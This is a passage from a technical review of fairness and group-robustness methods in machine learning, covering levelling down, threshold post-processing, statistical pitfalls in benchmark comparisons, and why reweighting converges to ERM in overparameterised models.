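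| Method | Accuracy, better group | Accuracy, worse group | True positive rate, better group | True positive rate, worse group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, one network per attribute | 94.5 | 90.1 | 73.9 | 61.3 |
| Parity penalty | 94.4 | 87.9 | 56.1 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive g-SMOTE | 94.4 | 90.4 | 74.1 | 59.8 |
| ERM, one network for all attributes | 93.7 | 89.5 | 72.3 | 57.1 |
| Separate classifier per group | 93.0 | 88.9 | 75.6 | 66.1 |

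The parity penalty reduces the gap in true positive rates from 12.5 points to 3.8, but it does so by lowering both groups' rates. It also lowers accuracy by 2.3 points for the worse-served group and hardly at all for the better-served one.

All seven existing methods in the study lowered accuracy for the worse-served group, but some of the losses were tiny, and not every method levelled down on the measure it was meant to equalise. Using a separate classifier for each group raised the true positive rate for both groups and narrowed the gap between them, but lowered accuracy by about half a point.

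Adaptive g-SMOTE, the researchers' own method, blends existing images into new ones and makes more of them for whichever group is doing worst. Like RandAugment in NH-Fair, it slightly improves accuracy for the worse-served group without making the groups more equal. Its gap in true positive rates between groups is 14.3 points, wider than ERM's.

The effect was larger with groups defined by both sex and label. Averaged over 32 attributes, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, but overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

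### When equality may be worth a cost

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object to levelling down on moral and legal grounds. If a cancer test becomes less sensitive for one group and no better for another, some patients are harmed and nobody benefits. They argue that levelling down shows too little concern for the people affected and defeats the purpose of equality law, which is to improve the position of disadvantaged groups.

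They propose minimum rates instead of equal ones. For example, a hospital could require a test to find at least 85% of cancers in every group. This rule gives the hospital no reason to make the test worse for a group that already exceeds the minimum. But it needs a second requirement, such as a limit on false alarms, because a test that flags everybody finds every cancer.

Their objection covers only losses that do nothing for the worse-off group, so it may not apply when the system allocates something scarce. If a clinic can scan only 100 people a week, a scan that one group loses can go to another. Giving people with the same need an equal chance of a scan may then be worth finding fewer cancers overall.

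But this is not a good argument for making the model less accurate, because worse risk scores waste scans whichever group gets them. It would usually be better to keep the most accurate scores and change how the clinic uses them to choose patients.

### Changing the thresholds instead of the model

Cruz and Hardt tested whether more complicated methods improve on post-processing. They used five tasks from US census surveys, such as predicting income or employment. Each dataset has 0.6 to 2.3 million rows, and the groups are four racial categories.

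"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" identifies two problems with earlier comparisons. First, researchers usually used post-processing to make error rates exactly equal across groups, while competing methods left some gap and so kept more accuracy. Second, the methods started from different models, so a method could look fairer at a given accuracy just because its underlying model was better.

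Cruz and Hardt measured unfairness as the largest difference between any two groups in either the true or the false positive rate. Their comparison had five steps:

1. They trained 1,000 models on each dataset. These covered four standard types of model, alone and combined with five fairness methods, with 50 random hyperparameter settings for each combination.
2. They "unprocessed" every model. On validation data, they gave each group the threshold that made the model most accurate, ignoring fairness. This removes the effect of the original thresholds and shows how good the model's risk scores are.
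3. They picked the single model with the highest accuracy after this step.
4. They post-processed that model. For each permitted level of unfairness, in steps of one percentage point, they found the group thresholds with the highest accuracy. This gave a curve of the best accuracy available at each level.
5. On test data, they compared this curve with the original 1,000 models. A fairness method would win if one of its models were more accurate than the curve at the same level of unfairness.

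No model was significantly above the curve on any dataset. The result was the same with only two racial groups and on a separate survey of healthcare use. This fits an earlier theorem that post-processing is close to optimal if a model's risk scores are close to the best possible ones. Cruz and Hardt think tree-based models produce such scores on tabular data.

On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method, so the result does not show that ERM always supplies the best model to start from. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation some of these methods use may improve the risk scores. They advise starting from the most accurate model, however it was trained.

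Post-processing can also level down. To make error rates exactly equal, it may have to randomise some decisions for the groups the model serves better, so two people from the same group with the same score can get different decisions. In one example, allowing a gap of five percentage points removed the need to randomise. Post-processing requires knowing each person's group when making the decision, which may be impossible or illegal.

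Cruz and Hardt did not test images, and the evidence from NH-Fair is mixed. On CelebA, OxonFair, which also uses post-processing, scored 78.1 on equalised odds, below ERM's 81.9. GapReg scored 93.9, with accuracy about one point lower than ERM's. But Tan and colleagues selected models by group accuracy rather than equalised odds, so these results do not directly test how much parity post-processing can achieve.

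## How much of a reported gain comes from tuning, selection and chance?

Tuning, selection and chance can explain most reported gains of one or two points over ERM, and sometimes much larger ones. In one study, choosing ERM models by worst-group instead of average accuracy raised worst-group accuracy by 15.6 points, more than twice the gain from the best specialised method.

The same problems weaken many findings that a method does not beat ERM. When a benchmark compares a dozen methods on a handful of datasets, the usual significance test often cannot detect an improvement, even one that appears on every dataset.

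### What researchers compare new methods with

Hort and colleagues surveyed fairness methods for tabular data up to mid-2022 and found 308 publications that compared a method with a baseline. Of these, 254 included the most basic baseline, the same model without the fairness method (usually ERM), and 54 did not.

No other fairness method was used for comparison in 44% of papers on methods that change the data, 36% of papers on methods that change the training and 31% of papers on methods that adjust the outputs. Only four papers included a classifier that gives everybody the same prediction and so has perfect parity.

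The experiments were also small. Publications used 2.7 datasets on average, and 70% applied their method to only one type of model. Of the 324 publications with experiments, 143 reported the number of runs on different data splits, and 36 described a separate validation set. The count of 36 may be too low, because the survey excluded validation sets used only to tune the underlying classifier.

### The best of 20 tries

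Suppose a new method is exactly as good as ERM, and the test accuracy of both is normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of one point. If a researcher runs ERM once, tries 20 versions of the new method and reports the best test score, the new method will look 1.9 points better on average.

| Tries for the new method | Average lead over one ERM run (points) | Chance of beating ERM |
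|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 83% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 95% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 99% |

Choosing hyperparameters on test data gives a method all of this advantage. Choosing them on validation data multiplies the advantage by the correlation between validation and test scores, so with a correlation of 0.5, the advantage after 20 tries is about 0.9 points. Part of it may be real, because some runs produce better models, but ERM would have gained just as much from 20 tries.

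Worst-group accuracy usually varies more than overall accuracy because it depends on fewer examples. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports a standard deviation of 3.7 points in worst-group accuracy across five ERM runs on CelebA with the same settings. With that much variation, the best of 20 equally good tries would beat a single run by about 6.9 points on average.

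Running each method with several random seeds helps, but three runs are few. If the standard deviation across seeds is one point and each method has three runs, the difference between their averages must reach about 2.3 points to be significant at the 5% level. With 20 runs each, a difference of about 0.6 points is enough.

### Small test sets

Running more seeds does not help if the test set is too small. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from a major 2023 conference on medical imaging, including 126 on classification. More than 80% of the papers claimed to beat earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers supported the claim with a significance test. The median lead in accuracy was one percentage point, and the median test set had 500 images.

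On a test set of 500 images, a one-point lead is five images. Suppose only the new method is right on 28 images and only the old one is right on 23. If the two were equally accurate, the new method would still lead by at least five on those 51 images about 29% of the time. With eight times as many images and the same proportions, a lead of at least one point would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. Christodoulou and colleagues likewise conclude from simulations that establishing a one-point gain requires a test set at least eight times the usual size.

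They also estimated the probability that each paper's top method was not really better than the runner-up. This probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and above 30% in 58% of them. Most of these claims could still be true, since a claim with a 30% chance of being wrong is probably right. However, the estimates account only for the limited number of test images, and not for trying many versions on the same test set, which would make false claims more likely.

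The researchers did not have the papers' raw predictions, so they used a separate private dataset to estimate how often two models are right on the same images. Their conclusions held when they varied this estimate. The papers cover medical imaging in general rather than fairness or robustness methods, but many gains from those methods are just as small.

### Weak baselines and fixed settings

An ERM baseline can also be weak because of the network or optimiser. In DomainBed, moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 helped more than any specialised method. A paper that copies an ERM score from an older network can therefore report a gain that comes from the network alone. The best optimiser depends on the dataset, and Tan and colleagues give SGD for CelebA and Adam for Fitz17k as examples.

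Even if every method gets the same settings, those settings may suit one method better than another. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reran seven fairness methods from the FFB benchmark on seven tabular datasets. They varied the batch size, learning rate and network, which FFB had kept fixed.

FFB had named the HSIC method the best compromise between accuracy and parity. On the Adult dataset, HSIC led under FFB's settings, but two other methods matched or beat it under other settings. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well failed to train properly, and two adversarial methods that had done poorly gave good parity scores.

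Ganesh and colleagues then kept each method's best compromises from all settings and seeds. Several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were on the German credit data. This shows that the fairness methods are hard to tell apart, but it doesn't show that they fail to beat ERM. Keeping the best runs across seeds also favours lucky runs, so the compromises probably look better than those a user could expect.

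No hyperparameter setting seems to be fair in general. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (January 2026) found no hyperparameters of logistic regression that consistently make predictions more or less fair across datasets. Every method, including ERM, therefore needs its own hyperparameter search on each dataset.

### Simple balancing as a baseline

Idrissi and colleagues asked whether specialised methods for rare groups do better than simply balancing the data. They used Waterbirds, CelebA (blond hair), MultiNLI and CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or non-toxic. Group sizes are very unequal in all four datasets, and class sizes are unequal in all but MultiNLI.

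"Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy" compares four baselines with ERM, Group DRO and JTT, which gives extra weight to examples that an earlier model got wrong. The baselines balance either classes or groups, by resampling or by discarding examples until every class or group is as small as the smallest.

The researchers tried 50 random hyperparameter combinations for each method on each dataset and ran each combination five times. They chose the hyperparameters and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so every method, including ERM, used group labels at this stage. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data, in per cent. The last column shows the average when they selected models by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels.

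| Method | Group labels in training? | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | Civil-Comments | Average | Average, selected without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| JTT | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Classes balanced by resampling | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Classes balanced by discarding | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | 45.2 |
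| Groups balanced by resampling | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Groups balanced by discarding | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Group DRO has the best average, but its lead over balancing the groups comes from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, it averages 81.3%, compared with 82.2% for balancing the groups by discarding examples and 75.5% for ERM. Among methods that don't use group labels in training, resampling the classes does better on average than JTT, which takes nearly twice as long to train. Comparing Group DRO or JTT only with ERM would therefore credit the method with a gain that simple balancing also gives.

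Balancing by discarding gets the highest score on Waterbirds while training on only 224 of the 4,795 images. It cuts each of the four groups to 56 images, the size of the smallest. As Idrissi and colleagues point out, either the task is too easy or the other methods make poor use of the images that balancing discards.

On MultiNLI, however, Group DRO beats the next best method by 8.4 points, far more than the variation between runs. The suggested reason is that so few MultiNLI examples contain a negation that a model must learn other features anyway. Balancing then throws away a lot of useful data to remove a mild correlation, whereas Group DRO can adjust its weights more gradually.

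### Group labels for only one method

In the last column of the table, ERM loses 15.6 points when the researchers select its models without group labels. A new method identical to ERM would therefore appear to beat it by 15.6 points if the researchers used group labels for validation with the new method but not with ERM.

The selection rule also changes the order of the methods. When group labels are used for selection, Group DRO has the highest average and JTT is slightly above ERM. Without them, discarding data to balance the groups does best, and JTT is 3.5 points below ERM.

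Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for selecting models than for training them. The size of the losses from selecting without group labels supports this, but the comparison may exaggerate the need for labels because average accuracy is a particularly bad selection rule when classes are unequal in size. In SubpopBench, choosing checkpoints by worst-class accuracy, which also needs no group labels, came within a few points of the best possible choice. A better selection rule might therefore provide much of the benefit that Idrissi and colleagues attribute to group labels.

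The two studies also give very different scores for ERM. On Waterbirds, ERM scored 69.1% in SubpopBench and 85.5% in the other study. This 16.4-point difference is almost as large as one of the biggest gains in SubpopBench, where DFR scored 89.0% and beat ERM by 19.9 points. DFR's score is only 3.5 points above ERM's in the other study. That comparison is not quite fair to DFR, which might also have improved with the longer search and better selection that ERM received there.

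### Why tuning can lead back to ERM

Like the invariance penalties in DomainBed, many other methods have a setting that turns them into ERM:

- Parity penalties have no effect when their coefficient is zero.
- JTT becomes ERM when examples that the earlier model got wrong appear only once in the training data.
- CVaR DRO becomes ERM when the "worst" share of examples that it averages over is 100%.
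- Post-processing changes nothing when every group keeps the original threshold.

Group DRO does not fit this pattern. If its weights start out equal and never change, it becomes training with balanced groups.

A selection rule based on ordinary accuracy tends to favour these settings. Let $\theta_\lambda$ be the model that minimises $L(\theta) + \lambda\,\text{gap}(\theta)$, where $L$ is the average loss. Take two penalty strengths, $\lambda < \mu$. Each model is at least as good as the other on its own objective, so

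$$L(\theta_\lambda) + \lambda\,\text{gap}(\theta_\lambda) \le L(\theta_\mu) + \lambda\,\text{gap}(\theta_\mu),$$
$$L(\theta_\mu) + \mu\,\text{gap}(\theta_\mu) \le L(\theta_\lambda) + \mu\,\text{gap}(\theta_\lambda).$$

Adding the two lines and simplifying gives $\text{gap}(\theta_\mu) \le \text{gap}(\theta_\lambda)$. The first line then gives $L(\theta_\lambda) \le L(\theta_\mu)$. A stronger penalty can therefore narrow the gap but cannot reduce the average loss, which is lowest when the penalty is zero.

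This result is exact only for the training loss and for models that fully minimise their objective. On new data, a penalty sometimes improves accuracy by reducing overfitting. But if the validation data come from the same distribution as the training data, average accuracy gives little reason to choose a strong penalty. On CelebA, for example, GapReg raised the equalised-odds score by 12 points but lowered accuracy by about one point, so anyone selecting by accuracy would have chosen ERM.

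When researchers select models by ordinary validation, a tie with ERM is little evidence of what a method can do. In an extreme case, IRM matched ERM on Colored MNIST under this rule but beat it easily when the researchers selected models on the test domain.

A method that includes ERM as a special case should do at least as well as ERM, apart from noise, if the selection rule is right and the hyperparameter search is thorough enough. When it does worse, an inadequate search may be the reason. Idrissi and colleagues gave the examples JTT misclassified a weight of at least four, which excluded ERM from the search. On CelebA, JTT scored 4.1 points lower than ERM.

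One solution is to report results for a range of settings instead of using a selection rule to pick one. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) does this for methods with an adjustable tolerance for unfairness, and plots the trade-off between fairness and performance. Readers can then see how much performance a method loses to reach a given level of parity.

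### Choosing the analysis after seeing the results

Researchers can also produce a gain without retraining any model if they choose datasets, groups, measures or selection rules after seeing results. Suppose a method has no effect and a researcher tests it on five independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one test is significant is about 23%. Real fairness measures are correlated, which reduces this figure, but researchers have many more than five to choose from. Hort and colleagues counted 109 in the literature.

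*ForkSCOPE* (2026) explains that even when a researcher runs only one test, the p-value can be invalid if the data influenced the choice of test, because different data would have led to a different test.

*One Model Many Scores* (2023) examines how evaluation choices affect fairness scores, using predictions of who has public health insurance. The same model got very different scores depending on how it was evaluated, so somebody could make a discriminatory model look fair just by changing the evaluation. The paper proposes multiverse analysis, which means running every reasonable combination of choices and reporting all the results.

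Multiverse analyses in other fields show how much such choices can matter. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reanalysed a published study in 3,072 ways, and only six analyses agreed with the original on all four outcomes. Agreement on all four is a strict standard, however, and for two of the outcomes few analyses gave the opposite result. The original findings were therefore often unconfirmed rather than reversed.

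*Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) recommends that researchers include a multiverse analysis in their original study and preferably register it in advance. For a new fairness method, they could commit to several definitions of the groups, several selection rules and the full list of datasets before training anything. This would not cover every choice. In a 2022 study that *ForkSCOPE* cites, many teams analysed the same question, and the differences the organisers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation in results.

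### What "not significantly better" means

Benchmarks can also miss a real improvement. Several, including MEDFAIR and NH-Fair, compare methods by rank. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) helped to establish this approach.

The Friedman test asks whether there are any differences among the methods at all. It ranks the $k$ methods on each of $N$ datasets, with 1 for the best, and computes each method's average rank $R_j$. If all methods were equally good, every average should be close to the middle rank, $(k+1)/2$. The test statistic measures how far the averages spread out from there:

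$$\chi_F^2 = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)} \sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(R_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2.$$

If this value is too large to be plausible by chance, the Nemenyi test compares the methods in pairs. Two methods count as different if their average ranks differ by at least

$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

where $q$ grows with the number of methods, to allow for the number of pairs. The sample size here is the number of datasets. Extra images or random seeds make each score more reliable, but they do not lower the threshold.

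Tan and colleagues applied these tests to ERM and 12 other methods on seven datasets. For 13 methods and a 5% significance level, $q$ is 3.313, according to code published by the GitHub user pavlin-policar (2019). The threshold is therefore

$$3.313 \times \sqrt{\frac{13 \times 14}{6 \times 7}} \approx 6.9.$$

This is more than half the range of ranks, which runs from 1 to 13. ERM's average rank is 6.1, based on the accuracy and AUC scores that Tan and colleagues report. Even a method that came first on every dataset would be only 5.1 places ahead, so no method could have been significantly better than ERM.

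The test would also miss gains in parity that are clearly real. MCDP beat ERM on equalised odds on all seven datasets, by more than six points on three of them. Yet the difference between their average ranks, 2.6 for MCDP and 7.5 for ERM, is 4.9, well below the threshold.

Whether a test finds a significant difference between two methods can also depend on which other methods are in the benchmark. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) describes a simulation in which one method was clearly better than another across 20 datasets. A direct comparison detected the difference 94% of the time, but a test based on mean ranks detected it only 4.6% of the time when three much stronger methods were included. In another example, adding three methods made two equally good ones look significantly different.

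### More sensitive tests

Comparing each method only with ERM, rather than with every other method, reduces the number of comparisons from 78 to 12. Demšar recommends this when the question is whether new methods improve on a standard one. For NH-Fair, it would lower the threshold from 6.9 ranks to about 6.0, but no method beats ERM by that much on overall performance.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the results of the two methods being compared. The simplest is the sign test, which counts the datasets on which each method wins. RandAugment has higher accuracy or AUC than ERM on all seven NH-Fair datasets. If the two were equally good, one of them would win all seven with probability $2/2^7$, or about 1.6%. The difference is not significant under the rank test, because RandAugment's average rank is 3.0, only 3.1 places ahead of ERM's. With 13 methods, a difference that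 large would need about 34 datasets to be significant.

However, RandAugment was the most successful of 12 methods on this measure, so a fair test must allow for 12 chances to find a winner. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by 12, which gives 0.4%. A sign test cannot reach that level with seven datasets. It would need at least nine, with a win on every one.

### Stating a margin

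It is more useful to ask whether a difference is large enough to matter than whether it is statistically significant. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) stress in *Time for a Change* that a non-significant test does not show that two classifiers are equally good. A significant result does not show that the difference matters either. When they compared two older classifiers on a small medical dataset, the p-value fell from 0.077 to 0.048 when they used 100 scores instead of 15, although the difference was almost certainly less than one point.

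An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a stated margin, such as one point of worst-group accuracy. A common version checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. Suppose two methods each beat ERM by 0.2 points on average, and neither gain is significant in an ordinary test. If the first method's standard error is 0.3, its interval runs from −0.3 to 0.7, and it is equivalent to ERM for practical purposes. If the second's is 1.0, its interval runs from −1.4 to 1.8, so it could still be more than a point better or worse than ERM.

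*Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (2016) describes a Bayesian alternative, which *Time for a Change* also recommends. This approach gives the probability that the difference between two methods lies within the margin, so a benchmark could report, for example, a 90% chance that a method is within one point of ERM.

In NH-Fair, RandAugment beats ERM by an average of 0.7 points, with a 90% interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.2. The two methods are equivalent if differences of up to two points count as negligible, but the result is inconclusive if the margin is one point. The calculation is rough because it mixes accuracy with AUC and treats seven very different datasets as a random sample. The true gain is probably somewhat smaller, because RandAugment was chosen for this comparison after the results were known.

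## Why does reweighting the training data often lead back to the ERM model?

Reweighting often leads back to the ERM model because a large enough network can fit every training example, which leaves no training errors for the weights to trade off. If the loss on every example is zero, the weighted average is zero whatever the weights are. But the weights still affect how the model changes during training, so reweighting can help if training stops early or something else prevents the model from fitting all the data.

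A model is overparameterised if it has more parameters than it needs to fit the training set, and it interpolates the data if it fits every example. There are usually many ways to interpolate the same data, and they can give very different predictions for new images. Experiments and theory both suggest that weighting the examples mostly doesn't change which of these solutions training reaches, provided training goes on for long enough.

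### Early evidence from deep networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs, with 5,000 training images of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect.

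On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% is somewhat inflated because each weighting's label was the majority vote of nine runs. Even so, we would expect models with such extreme weights to disagree far more if the weights still mattered.

The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. People usually fine-tune BERT, a language model, for three or four passes through the data, but in a test on recognising paraphrases, its predictions took over 100 passes to settle under the more extreme weights. The weights also still had some effect when Byrd and Lipton added an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, but not when they used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting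 in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeats some of these experiments and reaches the same conclusion.

### A theorem about reweighting

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a result for a broad class of methods. At each step $t$, these methods reduce a weighted loss

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)}\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

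where the weights $q_i^{(t)}$ add up to one and may change during training. ERM belongs to this class, with equal weights. So do fixed group weights, CVaR DRO and Group DRO.

In Group DRO, each example in group $k$ has weight $g_k/n_k$, where $n_k$ is the size of the group. The group weights follow the rule

$$g_k^{(t)} \propto g_k^{(t-1)} \exp\!\left(\nu\, \hat{R}_k^{(t-1)}\right),$$

where $\hat{R}_k$ is the group's average loss and $\nu$ sets how fast the weights change. As every group's loss approaches zero, the exponential approaches one and the weights stop moving.

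Invariance methods such as IRM and CORAL are outside this class because they add a term to the loss, so the theorem can't explain why they tie with ERM.

The simplest version concerns a linear model, $f(x) = \theta \cdot x$, with squared loss. It assumes that the training inputs are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), which requires at least as many parameters as examples. If the training loss goes to zero, the final $\theta$ depends on the training data and the starting point but not on the example weights. A second theorem shows that the loss goes to zero if the learning rate is small enough and each example's weight settles at a positive value.

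The proof is short. With learning rate $\eta$, each step of gradient descent is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)} x_i\left(\theta^{(t)} \cdot x_i - y_i\right).$$

Every update to $\theta$ is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. The weights change only the multiples, so the total change from the starting point always lies in the span of the inputs, the set of all such sums. When the $n$ inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point that training can reach from that start fits all $n$ labels, so a model that ends with zero loss must end there, whatever the weights.

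### A case worked by hand

Take two training examples, $x_1 = (1,0,1)$ with label 1 and $x_2 = (0,1,1)$ with label −1, and start from $\theta = (0,0,0)$. Training can only reach points of the form

$$\theta = a(1,0,1) + b(0,1,1) = (a,\; b,\; a+b).$$

Fitting the first label requires $2a + b = 1$, and fitting the second requires $a + 2b = -1$. The only solution is $a = 1$, $b = -1$, which gives $\theta = (1,-1,0)$.

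Many other models fit both labels. One is $(2,0,-1)$, but training from zero cannot reach it because its third number is not the sum of the first two. The table shows training with a learning rate of 0.5, once with equal weights and once with nine times as much weight on the first example.

| Steps | Equal weights | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.25, −0.25, 0.00) | (0.45, −0.05, 0.40) |
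| 10 | (0.94, −0.94, 0.00) | (0.74, −0.52, 0.22) |
| 100 | (1.00, −1.00, 0.00) | (1.00, −1.00, 0.00) |

After ten steps the two models are still quite different. After 100 they are the same to two decimal places.

The starting point does affect the final model. Training from $(1,1,-1)$ ends at $(2,0,-1)$, again whatever the example weights. Zhai and colleagues therefore suggest that more training data or a better starting point, such as a pretrained network, is more promising than new example weights. This is consistent with the large effect of pretraining in the benchmarks.

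The theorem was also demonstrated on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. ERM, fixed group weights and Group DRO all reached zero training loss and converged to the same parameters.

### From linear models to neural networks

The same result holds approximately for very wide networks trained with squared loss. Each parameter in these networks barely moves during training, so the network behaves much like a linear model. Zhai and colleagues show that for any new input, the difference between the outputs of the reweighted and ERM networks shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power −¼, so making the networks 16 times as wide halves the bound on this difference.

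A weak L2 penalty doesn't stop reweighting from leading back to the ERM model. If a wide enough network still gets its training loss below a small value $\epsilon$ with the penalty, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. In the six-image demonstration, a penalty of strength 0.1 again led all three methods to the same model. A penalty of strength 10 led them to different models, but the training loss no longer reached zero.

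Classifiers usually minimise the logistic loss (also called cross-entropy), which approaches zero as the model becomes more confident but never reaches it. The parameters therefore keep growing, and their direction determines the decision boundary. For a linear model on data it can separate perfectly, they grow in the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap between the boundary and the nearest examples.

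Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave the first formal account of why weights lose their effect here. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain that giving an example a weight of three is the same as including three copies of it. The copies are all at the same point, so they don't move the widest gap between the classes.

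Zhai and colleagues extended this result to weights that change during training. They could not extend it to wide networks trained without a regularisation penalty, because a network whose parameters grow without limit stops behaving like a linear model. The theory therefore applies only by analogy to the most common way of training classifiers.

### Strong regularisation and early stopping

The paper that introduced Waterbirds also showed that Group DRO depends on keeping the model from fitting all the training data. Sagawa and colleagues compared Group DRO with ERM under standard training until the model fitted almost every example, with a very strong L2 penalty (10,000 times the usual one on Waterbirds), and with only a few passes over the data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

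| Dataset | Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard training, Group DRO was no better than ERM on CelebA and hardly better on MultiNLI, as the theory predicts. But on Waterbirds it was 16.9 points ahead, even though both models fitted every training image. Sagawa and colleagues report no improvement, which is wrong for Waterbirds. One possible reason for the gain is batch normalisation, a rescaling step inside the network. Byrd and Lipton found that weighting the training examples still had some effect in networks that used it. But the CelebA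 model was the same type of network and did not improve on ERM.

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the strong penalty and early stopping also made ERM worse, so those comparisons exaggerate Group DRO's advantage. When a model cannot fit all the training data, ERM favours the large groups. On Waterbirds with early stopping, ERM correctly classified only 7.1% of the training images in its worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues also tuned the penalty and stopping point separately for each method. With this tuning, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% with groups sampled equally and 91.4% for Group DRO. On MultiNLI, equal sampling reached 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%, while Group DRO reached 77.7%. The Waterbirds results may still overstate the advantage over ERM, since Idrissi and colleagues later got 85.5% from ERM with a longer hyperparameter search.

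Reweighting can help when training stops early because it can make a network learn rare classes sooner. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Under ERM, the network distinguished the two common digits from each other by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at about step 183. With class weights, it learned all these distinctions by about step 70.

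They reproduced this in a simplified model that treats each example's features as free parameters and uses squared loss. Let $R$ be the number of examples in a common class divided by the number in a rare one. The delay between learning the first and last distinction, as a multiple of the time taken to learn the first, is

$$\sqrt{R} - 1 \quad \text{for ERM, and} \quad \frac{\sqrt{2(R+1)}}{\sqrt{R}+1} - 1 \quad \text{with weights.}$$

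The weights are inversely proportional to the square root of class size. If common classes are 100 times as large as rare ones, ERM takes 10 times as long to learn the last distinction as the first. With weights, the last distinction takes only 1.3 times as long as the first. Both versions end at the same solution, so weighting helps only before training converges. The analysis covers only training data, although in the experiment, performance on rare digits in the test set also improved earlier with weights.

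Early stopping also limits how much the theory can explain about benchmarks, because the theorems are about models trained to the end. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not cover early stopping, but point out that reweighting methods failed to beat ERM in DomainBed and WILDS even with it. Those failures are a good reason to doubt that early stopping is a general remedy, but they need another explanation. For unseen domains, an obvious one is that reweighting cannot add examples from a domain missing from the training data.

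### Why discarding data can work when weighting fails

Discarding examples from the large groups gives the same balance as weighting, but it can lead to a different model. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) tested this on CelebA with networks of different sizes. With group weights, the worst-group error was 25.6% for the smallest network and above 60% for networks large enough to fit all the training data. Discarding data until the groups were equal in size left 3.4% of the images, and a large network trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small weighted network's.

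Their explanation is that training favours solutions that need little memorising. Suppose there are 1,000 bird pictures, the background matches the bird in 950 of them, and the bird is hard to make out in 10%. A model that relies on the background has to memorise the 50 pictures where it doesn't match, while a model that relies on the bird has to memorise about 100, so training favours the background. If we discard matching pictures until only 50 are left alongside the 50 non-matching ones, relying on the background still means memorising 50, but relying on the bird means memorising only about 10. Reweighting keeps all 1,000 pictures, so the numbers to memorise stay at 50 and about 100, and training still favours the background.

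Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues proved a version of this for linear models in which training finds the solution with the smallest parameters that separates the classes. In these models, memorising an example makes the parameters larger. In simulations, larger models did worse on the smallest groups only if the groups were very unequal in size and the misleading feature was less noisy than the true one. Larger models can also help in practice, as in NH-Fair, where a larger pretrained network raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

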